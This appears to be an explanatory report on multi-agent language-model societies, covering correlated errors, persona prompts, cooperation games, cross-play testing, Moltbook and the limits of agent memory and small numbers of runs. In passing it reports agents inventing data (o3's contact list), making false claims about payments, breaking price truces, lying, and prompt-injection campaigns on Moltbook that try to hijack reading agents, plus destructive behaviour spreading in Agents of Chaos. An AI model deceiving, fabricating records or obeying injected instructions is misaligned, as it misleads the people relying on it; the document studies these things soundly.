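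Pairs of different models showed the same pattern in a weaker form. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

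A mixed population may therefore contain less variety than its list of models suggests. The AI Village agents' shared search for a contact list that o3 had invented is consistent with this. But models with similar knowledge can behave very differently, as the crime totals in Emergence World showed.

### Can personalities supply the variety?

Builders of agent societies usually prompt each agent with its own personality, role and history, which might compensate for the agents sharing one model. Several studies have measured how much these prompts change behaviour.

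In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each game, an agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The researchers gave ten personalities to each of three models and ran 1,890 sessions.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Agents talked most during the outbreak, read most about the computer fault and ran the most tests after the theft. These habits fit the stereotypes of each setting but often didn't help. For two of the three models, agents that talked more during the outbreak were less successful, and so were those that ran more tests after the theft.

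This evidence is mixed for agent societies, where the residents of a town share one story. Within a story, personality mattered a great deal. With one model, success in the outbreak game ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the personality. But the story also led agents with different personalities into the same unhelpful habits, and varying the personalities is supposed to prevent such shared errors.

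Concrete wording made personalities more consistent. An agent that "prefers learning through conversation" favours a particular action, and this personality had recognisably similar effects across the games, unlike one based on high-level thinking. When Wang and colleagues replaced the action words in one description with abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95 per cent. The prompts that create variety most reliably are therefore close to instructions, like "take what you can" in Blackbox's role in Emergence World. Experimenters who use such prompts supply the variety themselves, along with some of the conflict that follows.

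Personality prompts have also been unreliable in games of strategy. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, found that most of these prompts had weak effects and one backfired. When the model Haiku had to choose between capturing a piece and staying safe, it captured 66 per cent of the time by default, but 88 per cent when told to play safely.

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) found that personality prompts alone made little difference to how models played. The prompts had more effect when the researchers used a personality questionnaire to turn each personality into rules of play. But agents that score differently on a questionnaire won't necessarily act differently. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites several studies in which models' descriptions of their own personalities didn't match their behaviour.

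When Ballestero and colleagues gave models personas based on their human participants, copies' answers matched less often. But personas change an agent's inclinations more than its knowledge. A suspicious merchant and a trusting priest that run on the same model are likely to fall for the same trick if the model doesn't recognise it.

### How copies settle on conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game to study coordination among copies of one model. The software repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention the larger group.

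The group received no reward for agreeing, but with three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents may have needed little insight into each other to reach agreement. In a version of the game with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. A simple mathematical model of the game, with no language model in it, produced a similar path to agreement.

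Copies of one model also share biases that are hard to see in a single agent. The Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often on their first turn, but by their third they chose M about 56 per cent of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Every copy leaned the same way, so the group usually settled on M. In the ten-letter game, different models favoured different letters, so a mixed group might take longer to agree. Ashery and colleagues left experiments with mixed groups to future work.

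The experiments did test how well a convention holds up against outsiders. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of these committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group had favoured. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25 per cent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any outsiders. Quick agreement among copies of a model is therefore weak evidence of how firmly they will stick to what they agreed.

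The naming game is very simple. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated over multiple days. This suggests that test worlds may understate what agents can do together.

### Do copies trust each other?

Copies of a model could trust each other because they recognise each other, or because the model tends to trust any partner. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested recognition with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so a player earns more that round by keeping it. But both players earn 16 points a round if they contribute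 everything, and only 10 if they contribute nothing.

The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent, and others that they were playing themselves. The second claim was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o faced Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 faced Qwen3. Telling models they were playing themselves changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, raising some and lowering others. GPT-4o, for example, gave 2.3 points less under this claim when both prompts stressed the common good, and 3 points more when both stressed self-interest.

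These effects were fragile. When the researchers repeated the games with reworded prompts that neither asked for reasoning nor reminded the models each round who their opponent was, no average changed by more than 1.3 points, and some effects reversed. In a third experiment with four real copies, Sonnet 4 agents told to value the common good gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves. Recognition can therefore increase or reduce trust. It may matter less in a simulated town, where agents know each other by name and occupation.

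The donor game is a better test of whether a trusting model produces a trusting society. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, the software pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. The pairings prevent recipients from giving anything back to their donors. But donors can see how much the recipient gave last time, how generous the agent it gave to had been before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

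At the end, the richer half survives, and six newcomers write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This repeats for ten generations. If every donor gave everything, half the agents would hold 30 units after the first round and the other half would hold nothing. The larger holding would then double in each of the next 11 rounds, bringing the final average to 30,720 units per agent.

The researchers ran each of three 2024 models five times, always in single-model populations:

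- Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations in three runs. In those runs, the first generation gave at least 50 per cent on average. In the two failures, it gave 44 and 47 per cent.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash agents sometimes improved for a while before cooperation collapsed.
- GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs.

GPT-4o's agents were copies too, so sharing a model wasn't enough to make them trust each other. The variation between Claude runs also suggests that small differences at the start can determine whether a society cooperates.

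In another version, donors could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents hardly ever punished, but they did better on average when punishment was available.

A population of cooperative copies can also hide how easily an agent is exploited. If everyone is generous, an agent that gives to anybody earns exactly as much as one that gives only to the generous. Their earnings differ only when another agent cheats, which may never happen in a population of generous copies.

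The final strategies give some idea of what could happen in a mixed game. In the tenth generation, one Claude agent opened by giving 62 per cent of its resources, and one GPT-4o agent by giving 6 per cent. The Claude agent would later give about 81 per cent to a recipient if the whole visible record showed gifts of 62 per cent, but about 29 per cent to a recipient that had just given 6 per cent. It is unknown whether this difference is enough to make stinginess unprofitable. Vallinder and Hughes list the lack of mixed populations among their study's limitations.

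They also cite a standard condition, qb > c, under which reputation can deter cheats. In it, b is the benefit of a gift, c is its cost, and q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Here b is twice c, so q must be above one half. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) later added public gossip to a similar game between self-interested agents. Gossip can raise q. This should help most when an agent meets strangers, whose habits it can't guess from its own.

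### Winning among copies and losing to others

Cross-play tests an agent with partners or opponents of a different kind from those it usually meets, and it can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose two models trade in pairs. Model A makes generous offers and doesn't check deliveries, while Model B checks every delivery and sends less than it promised. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| | When trading with A | When trading with B |
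|---|---|---|
| A earns | 8 | 3 |
| B earns | 7 | 5 |

Model A earns more than model B when each is in a town of its own copies (8 versus 5), but less when the two models meet (3 versus 7).

The better choice depends on who else is in the market. In a large population with random pairings, let p be the share of agents that run on A. An A agent earns 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p on average, and a B agent earns 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p. A is ahead only if it makes up more than two thirds of the population. With equal numbers of each, A earns 5.5 and B earns 6.

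A single mixed town, such as the one in Emergence World, therefore shows how models fare only in that mixture. Testing every pairing of four models takes ten combinations, including each model with its own copies, and each combination needs repeated runs.

### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, already had a method for this. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, separate the agents being tested, the focal population, from a background population that they have never met. A test works as follows:

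1. The focal agents train together in a game world.
2. The researchers separately train background agents to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning a polluted river only if others are cleaning it.
3. Both groups enter the same world, and the focal agents get no further training.
4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, which usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and often have to work out the local conventions. In universalization mode, every agent is a copy of one trained agent, so this mode is the closest of the three to a single-model town.

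The invented traders show how much the mode can matter. Suppose ten agents each trade once with each of the rest, and the other model supplies the background population.

| Mode | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization: ten copies | 8 | 5 |
| Resident: seven copies, three others | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Visitor: one copy, nine others | 3 | 7 |

The score leaves out the background agents' rewards because in a zero-sum game the total across all agents is always zero. Leibo and colleagues record those rewards separately, which can show whether the focal agents succeeded at others' expense.

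The first version of Melting Pot had 21 game worlds and more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded it to over 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. The original experiments found a reversal much like the one in the table. In two games, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own, but their test scores were closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In the river game, however, only the agents trained for the group's reward learned to do significantly better than random.

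Playing with copies can also be a harder test than playing with familiar partners. In a game about chemical reactions, one type of agent performed well in training but badly in universalization mode, where every player is a copy of the same agent. Some of these agents had learned to specialise in certain jobs and rely on other agents for the rest, so a group of copies left the other jobs undone.

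Language models may be less naive about defectors, since their training text describes cheats and con artists. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that adapted the method to language models. Agents had to haggle, agree on a pub or organise collective action at work, in both resident and visitor modes. They then faced new scenarios, and the five best played each other in a final. The agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

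Entrants could submit only a scaffold, so nobody could win by paying for a more powerful model. This was fairer, but the contest compared scaffolds and didn't show which models do well against other models.

### Agents from many owners

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's contributions, opened in January 2026 and is closer to the mixture agents might meet outside a laboratory. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that many of its agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents, running on various scaffolds, and that the site's homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents. But different owners can choose the same model, so millions of agents might run on only a few models.

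*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them. Conformity therefore also occurs outside laboratory groups of copies of one model. But it is hard to separate the effect of shared models from that of social pressure without knowing which models the agents ran on.

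The top 10 per cent of posts on Moltbook received 96.64 per cent of upvotes, according to an analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). This doesn't show that the most upvoted posts came from better strategies, because early votes can attract more votes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the posting is meaningfully social or "largely an as-if performance".

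There is some evidence of hostile behaviour between strangers. Najarro and colleagues describe an archive of Moltbook activity that includes spam and prompt injection campaigns, in which posts contain instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. In some discussions, other agents replied with corrections.

A clever campaign on Moltbook may be the work of a person, so it isn't clear whose strategy such campaigns reveal. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop, but owners can still instruct their agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report by Wiz that calls the site "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

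*Agents of Chaos*, a smaller study that Najarro and colleagues also review, used six agents running on different models, including Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could message each other, send emails and run commands on their own virtual computers. Useful procedures spread between them, but so did unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour. Using different models evidently did not stop mistakes from spreading, but finding out whether it slowed the spread would require a comparison with six copies of one model.

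## What short memories do not test

Putting different models in one society gives an agent unfamiliar opponents. But the agent can respond to what they did last week only if it receives some record of it, and in most of these worlds it receives little. An agent's memory can be "short" in any of four ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Four ways to lose the past

Suppose an agent lends a neighbour 10 units of energy and never gets them back. The unpaid loan may fail to affect what the agent does later because:

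- it no longer fits in the context window, so the scaffold has dropped it
- the agent condensed its notes and left the loan out, or changed "lent" to "gave"
- the loan is still in the memory store, but a formula like Smallville's ranked other memories higher
- the run ended, or one of the two died, before the neighbour asked for another loan

An experimenter can separate the first three by finding where the record disappears. If the loan is in the store but not in the prompt, retrieval failed. If it appears only in the raw log, the agent or the scaffold lost it earlier. The experimenter can also add a sentence about the loan to the prompt, and if the agent still lends again, the problem isn't memory. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, agents made false claims about payments although most had looked at their bank records within the past simulated day.

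The table gives the limit that probably matters most in each of the main worlds. These are judgements based on the designs, because the builders haven't measured the effect of each limit.

| World | What the agent has to go on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Selected entries from a full record | Retrieval, and a run of two days |
| Project Sid | Short-term and long-term stores | Length of run (about 20 minutes in the village and tax experiments) |
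| AI Village | A file that the agent condenses, plus a search tool | Summarising |
| TerraLingua | The current step and a note of up to 250 tokens | A window that the designers kept small, and a life of at most 100 steps |
| Emergence World | Event record, diary and relationship file | Retrieval of events that the relationship file leaves out |

GovSim's fishing game lasts at most 12 rounds, so a full game would fit in almost any context window. Its short length is its only serious limitation.

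According to *TerraLingua*, agents are prompted to keep their notes within 150 tokens, and the software deletes the beginning of any note longer than 250. The note is even more restrictive than its size suggests, because the agent writes a new one at every step and a fact survives only if the agent keeps copying it. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of copying a fact at each step, the fact has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 steps (0.95²⁰). One agent's note read "Took 10 energy from being12. Will investigate the artifact at (-1,6) next." To retaliate much later, being12 would have had to keep copying its own record of the theft.

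### Strategies that need a record

Reciprocity requires an agent to know how each partner has treated it. TerraLingua starts with 20 agents, so each has 19 possible partners. At 10 tokens per partner, a list of their latest actions would take 190 tokens. That is more than the prompt allows, and the agent also needs to remember where the food is.

Reputation takes more space because it depends on how agents treat third parties. A group of 20 agents has 380 pairs of an actor and an agent it affects (20 × 19), so a 10-token entry for each pair would take 3,800 tokens.

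An agent making a long-term investment has to remember what it expects in return. A resident of Emergence World might give its neighbours credits now in the hope of winning their votes next week. If it forgets who received the credits, it can't ask them for their votes, and its gifts will look like generosity.

Deception may demand the most memory, because the deceiver has to keep track of the truth, the false version and who has heard it. If the agent that wrote FoodWarning1 dropped the plan from its private note and later read its own warning, it might believe that food was scarce in the south. In the AI Village, o3 made a similar mistake when it invented placeholder data and later took it for real.

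A world where agents have very short memories is therefore a weak test of whether a model could carry out these strategies. Agents that never hold a grudge may be forgiving, or they may not remember that anyone wronged them.

### How long a punishment must last

Game theory gives an idea of how much memory is enough for reciprocity. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent punishment deters defection if the chance of another round is at least one half. Suppose instead that the victim punishes for only k rounds before it forgets the defection, after which both players cooperate again.

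Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a player values a point in the next round relative to a point now. (If players care only about their total points, d equals the chance of another round.) A defector still gains 2 points at once, but it now loses 2 points only in each of the next k rounds. Defection doesn't pay if the later losses are at least as large as the gain:

2(d + d² + … + dᵏ) ≥ 2, or d + d² + … + dᵏ ≥ 1

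With k = 1, this requires d = 1, so the players must value the next round exactly as much as this one. With k = 2, d must be at least the positive solution of d + d² = 1, about 0.62.

Punishment also interrupts cooperation when agents defect by mistake. The last column below assumes that a mistake occurs in one of every 20 cooperative rounds and triggers the same punishment as a deliberate defection. The players then cooperate for 20 rounds on average before k rounds of punishment, so they spend k/(20 + k) of the time punishing.

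| Rounds of punishment (k) | Smallest d that deters defection | Share of rounds spent punishing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 80 | 0.50 | 80% |

Almost all of the deterrence comes from the first three rounds. After that, remembering for longer mostly means punishing mistakes for longer.

However, agents with short memories can still punish each other indefinitely. Suppose two agents can see only the previous round and defect whenever it contains a defection. After the first defection, each round of retaliation triggers the next, even once neither agent can see how the conflict began. To stop retaliating after k rounds, agents need a rule that distinguishes the original offence from the response to it.

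### When more memory reduced cooperation

The largest experiment on memory length found that too much history can be as bad as none. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that another round would follow with a high probability, such as 99 per cent, and asked them to maximise long-term rewards. They varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from 0 to 80 and ran each setting three times.

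| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 0% | 51% | 45% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 35% |

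Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced the rate of cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but the size of the reduction varied widely. They class Mistral-7B as affected in all four games, although its rate in the trust game fell by only 3 percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds of history. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation almost disappeared.

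A model might cope badly with long histories because of their length or because of what they contain. To find out, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history was the main problem. (The same result shows how useful it would be to a defector to be able to edit its victim's memory.)

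Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one setting with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9 per cent of the time when it had to reason first. Writing out its reasoning let the model list past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation rate in the trust game with 80 rounds of history rose from 35 to 100 per cent. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate regardless of the history, which could make it easy to exploit.

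Less cooperation doesn't always mean worse strategy. When agents that saw 80 rounds played the trust game against agents that saw 2, the long-memory agents cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Liu and colleagues describe the long-memory agent as the toxic component, and groups containing such agents earned less overall. But in a prisoner's dilemma, at least, the player that defects more often earns more than its partner. To judge the strategy, we would need to know what each side earned and what the long-memory agent would have earned by forgiving.

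A much smaller memory had a large effect in a population where agents could move. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a two-dimensional plane. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. The researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour an agent could see.

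| Past encounters shown | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The agents formed large, stable clusters of cooperators when they had no memory, but scattered and defected when they had assigned personalities and a memory of three encounters. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few distrustful personalities started the decline. The set-up also contributed many defections. About half the agents began as defectors, and the software randomly flipped 3 per cent of later choices, so the records included defections that no agent had chosen.

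In Liu and colleagues' games, agents with no history usually cooperated much less than those with one or two rounds of history, but in Hishiki's study, agents with no history cooperated most. This is probably because Hishiki's agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so they knew whom to approach even without memory.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models more narrowly. It ran six models against each other, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it made no clear difference whether the agents saw two, three or four past rounds, as the formula above predicts. A defector in this version gains 1 point and loses 1 in each round of punishment, so the same inequality applies. Even with the least favourable settings tested, two rounds of memory and a 70 per cent chance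 of continuing, the expected loss is 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19 points, which is more than the 1 point gained.

When partners changed every round and agents had to rely on reputation, agents earned more with shorter histories. Across four games, Tewolde and colleagues scaled earnings so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation. Agents that kept the same partner scored 0.59. Agents that changed partners scored 0.32 when they could see what the new partner had done, and 0.23 when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, the extra information should help, because it shows whether a defection was unprovoked or a justified punishment. But these agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

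### Records outside the agent

Agents may not need good private memories if they share documents, just as people rely on contracts, reviews and land registers instead of memory. Theory partly supports this. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) recounts earlier work which found that some well-known reputation rules become unstable when agents keep private, incomplete records that diverge. A shared record gives all agents the same entries to judge by.

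The gossip experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* show this most clearly. One agent in each pair, the donor, decided whether to help the other, which would lower its own payoff by c and raise the recipient's by b. The donor became a recipient in the next round, and no pair met twice. If future donors help only those with a clean record, a donor who helps gives up c now to receive b one round later. With a discount factor γ, helping is worthwhile if γb ≥ c.

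Without a public log, this incentive to cooperate disappears because the next donor can't know what the last one did. Six of the eight models never cooperated without the log, and the other two did so 8 and 36 per cent of the time. When recipients could post comments on a public log, cooperation rose to between 60 and 100 per cent. Cooperation fell sharply when they could post only ones and zeros with no agreed meaning. Letting agents store private reflections helped some weaker models but wasn't the main cause of cooperation.

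This shows that a public log can support reputation, but not that it can replace private memory in long relationships, because no pair met again and so a private grudge would have been useless. Private experience helped agents spot lies. When two attackers praised each other and falsely accused everyone else, agents running on the stronger models checked the gossip against what they had seen themselves.

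*TerraLingua* describes a world where agents could write whatever they liked. One agent left markers along a path, and others later used them to find their way and gather food. After being11 and being14 stole energy from each other, being11, which had stolen first, announced that it was creating an "interaction_log" to document "mutual energy theft". A later reader might conclude that both were equally to blame. Any agent that reached the log could also rewrite it.

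When the researchers made such texts unreadable, altruism fell to 0.31 labels per agent. Shared texts may therefore have helped agents treat each other well, even though the populations without them lasted longer.

Enforceable agreements reduce the need for memory further. In CoopEval's contract condition, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, and the software made the payments. Agents scored 0.80 without any history of each other's behaviour. Emergence World's vote buyers had no such contracts.

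Public records can't make up for a short private memory when an agent needs to keep a plan secret. The agent can put a false account of its plan in a shared document, but it has to keep the real plan somewhere its rivals can't read it. A world with good public records and little room for private notes can therefore test reputation fairly well but sustained deception poorly.

### Stored mistakes

Forgetting can help an agent when its memory is wrong. During the AI Village's merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the results in its memory as software bugs. Tekofsky explains that these notes led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too.

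The problem was that the notes recorded an interpretation instead of an observation. Twenty notes that say "I clicked and nothing happened" shouldn't favour a bug over a misclick, because you would expect that result from either, but 20 notes that say "another bug" look like 20 pieces of evidence for bugs.

The Village has only one instance of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would have developed the same belief. During a later goal, the agents gave each other "therapy nudges", which included reminders to check where a bug came from. These reminders are a sensible remedy because a teammate doesn't share the agent's memory file, although it may share the false belief.

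*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tested such a belief by editing agents' memories. One agent was among the worst in its group at building towers. Its memory file contained the false belief that the "Place" action couldn't stack blocks reliably and that it should use "Throw" instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Erasing a useful rock-breaking technique from another agent's memory made it worse at building towers. These comparisons were small, using five one-hour runs, but they show that particular memory entries helped or hurt performance.

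A false belief like this can persist because it stops the agent from testing it. An agent that thinks placing blocks doesn't work will stop placing them, so it never discovers its mistake. The same could happen with grudges. If an agent wrongly records a neighbour as a thief and avoids it from then on, the neighbour has no chance to show that it is honest.

One agent's error can also spread into the whole group's memories, as happened with o3's contact list. To separate lasting beliefs from momentary conformity, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) first exposes an agent to peers who agree on something false. The agent then summarises the conversation, and the researchers question it again alone, with only its summary to refer to. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies how deliberately planted claims spread, and notes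 that this risk of persistent memory has received far less attention than its benefits.

### What longer windows have changed

Context window size is now much less of a constraint. In Emergence World's mixed town, the Claude agent Lovely took 4,046 actions. At 50 tokens each, a complete log would take about 200,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once. But if Lovely reread the growing log before every action, it would process about 400 million tokens over the run. The remaining limit is therefore largely cost, which gives designers a reason to keep using summaries and retrieval even when the whole history would fit.

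Summaries still go wrong, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's "context collapse" warning showed in 2026. Emergence World keeps the original log next to the summary, so agents can correct such errors, but only if they check the log.

Search tools have made stored facts easier to find, but they work best when an agent knows it has forgotten something. For example, the AI Village agents that forgot they had a Twitter account had no reason to search for one.

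Memory tools cannot make a run longer. The AI Village has the longest runs, with individual agents that have worked for months, but it usually gives them a common goal, so they have little reason to hold grudges or deceive each other. The worlds with sharper conflicts last days, or a few dozen decisions per agent.

It is also unclear whether stronger models make better use of a long record. Several of the better models in Liu and colleagues' study mentioned past defections in up to about 90 per cent of their reasoning and still cooperated, so a long record of bad behaviour doesn't have to lead to permanent retaliation. But that study used open-weight models well behind the current frontier. CoopEval used newer models but never showed them more than four rounds.

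## What a run can show about capability

An agent that never retaliates may have forgotten the offence, may not know how to retaliate, or may not want to. The log of a single run can look the same in all three cases. People draw three different kinds of conclusion from agent societies, and a log can support some better than others. The truces in Vending-Bench Arena give an example of each.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
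|---|---|---|
| Existence: agents can do this | A model can talk its rivals into a price floor and then undercut it | One episode, with logs that confirm it |
| Rate: agents do this so often | A model breaks a truce in 20 per cent of runs | A fixed definition of the event and many independent runs |
| Competence: agents do this to good effect | A model breaks a truce when that pays and keeps it when it doesn't | Outcomes with and without the behaviour, against opponents that respond in different ways |

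A single run can show only that a behavior is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent price cut in July 2026 shows that a model can set a price floor and then undercut it, but not whether Sol would do so again in a fresh run.

A high rate of truce-breaking doesn't show competence. An agent that breaks every truce may lose money, while a shrewd agent may break only the one in fifty that is worth breaking. Undercutting pays only against rivals that are slow to respond, so an experimenter could set up some rivals that respond within a day and others that take a week. A competent seller would undercut only the slow ones.

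Long logs also make it easy to mistake an accident for a plan. The logs from Emergence World's five towns contain 70,489 actions. If agents made a clever-looking move by chance once in every 10,000 actions, the logs would contain about seven such moves, and those are the ones people would write about.

### None in five runs

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs. The chance that it is absent from n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

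p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For five runs, it gives 1 − 0.05^0.2, or about 45 per cent. A behaviour that occurs in nearly half of all runs would still be missing from all five about one time in twenty.

| Independent runs without the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its rate |
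|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Studies in this field commonly use five runs per condition. Claude Haiku 4.5's fishers failed to last 12 rounds in any of Rehm's five abundant runs, but their true success rate could be as high as 45 per cent. In GovSim, each of the eight weakest models failed in all 15 of its runs. Even if the three scenarios count as repeats of one test, each model's true success rate could still be as high as 18 per cent.

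Cheaper simulations can be run many times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs and reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each with a different random seed.

A single positive result gives just as little information about the rate. If a behaviour appears in the only run, its true rate could be as low as 5 per cent. Even that lower bound does not hold if someone picked the run because it showed the behaviour.

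More runs can give a better estimate of how often agents do something, but they can't prove that agents are unable to do what they never did. Haiku's fishers usually succeeded once Rehm let them pass laws, so their earlier failures only showed how Haiku performed under one set of rules. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for an event they didn't find, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions are useful for agent societies. The first flagged lie in Emergence World's Claude town came on the tenth day, so stopping the run a day earlier would have missed it.

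Experimenters can test an ability more directly by asking for the behaviour. If agents never deceive each other, an experimenter can instruct one to mislead its neighbours about food. If it does this well, it was honest earlier because it lacked a reason or inclination to deceive, not because it lacked the ability. If it fails, that is further evidence that it lacks the ability, but only for that model in that scaffold.

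### A thousand agents in one world

A large population can't make up for a small number of runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from wireless networking, where a single run can produce a million data packets. The packets all share one network layout and one random seed, so treating them as a million experiments, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, makes the results look far more precise than they are.

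How bad the mistake is depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. It measures how much more alike two agents from the same world are than two agents from different worlds. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 they are identical. The effective number of independent agents among n agents in one world is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of agents is 1,000/(1 + 99.9), or about 10. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At the same correlation, Smallville's 25 agents would count as 7.4, and a million agents would count as 10. But ten separate worlds of 25 agents would count as 74.

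A correlation of 0.1 is ordinary in studies of groups of people, where most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) estimated this correlation for language-model agents. In each run, eight copies of one model talked in pairs about how to divide a budget, for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets, and the researchers recorded how much its answers changed. The estimated correlation between copies ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the top of that range, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

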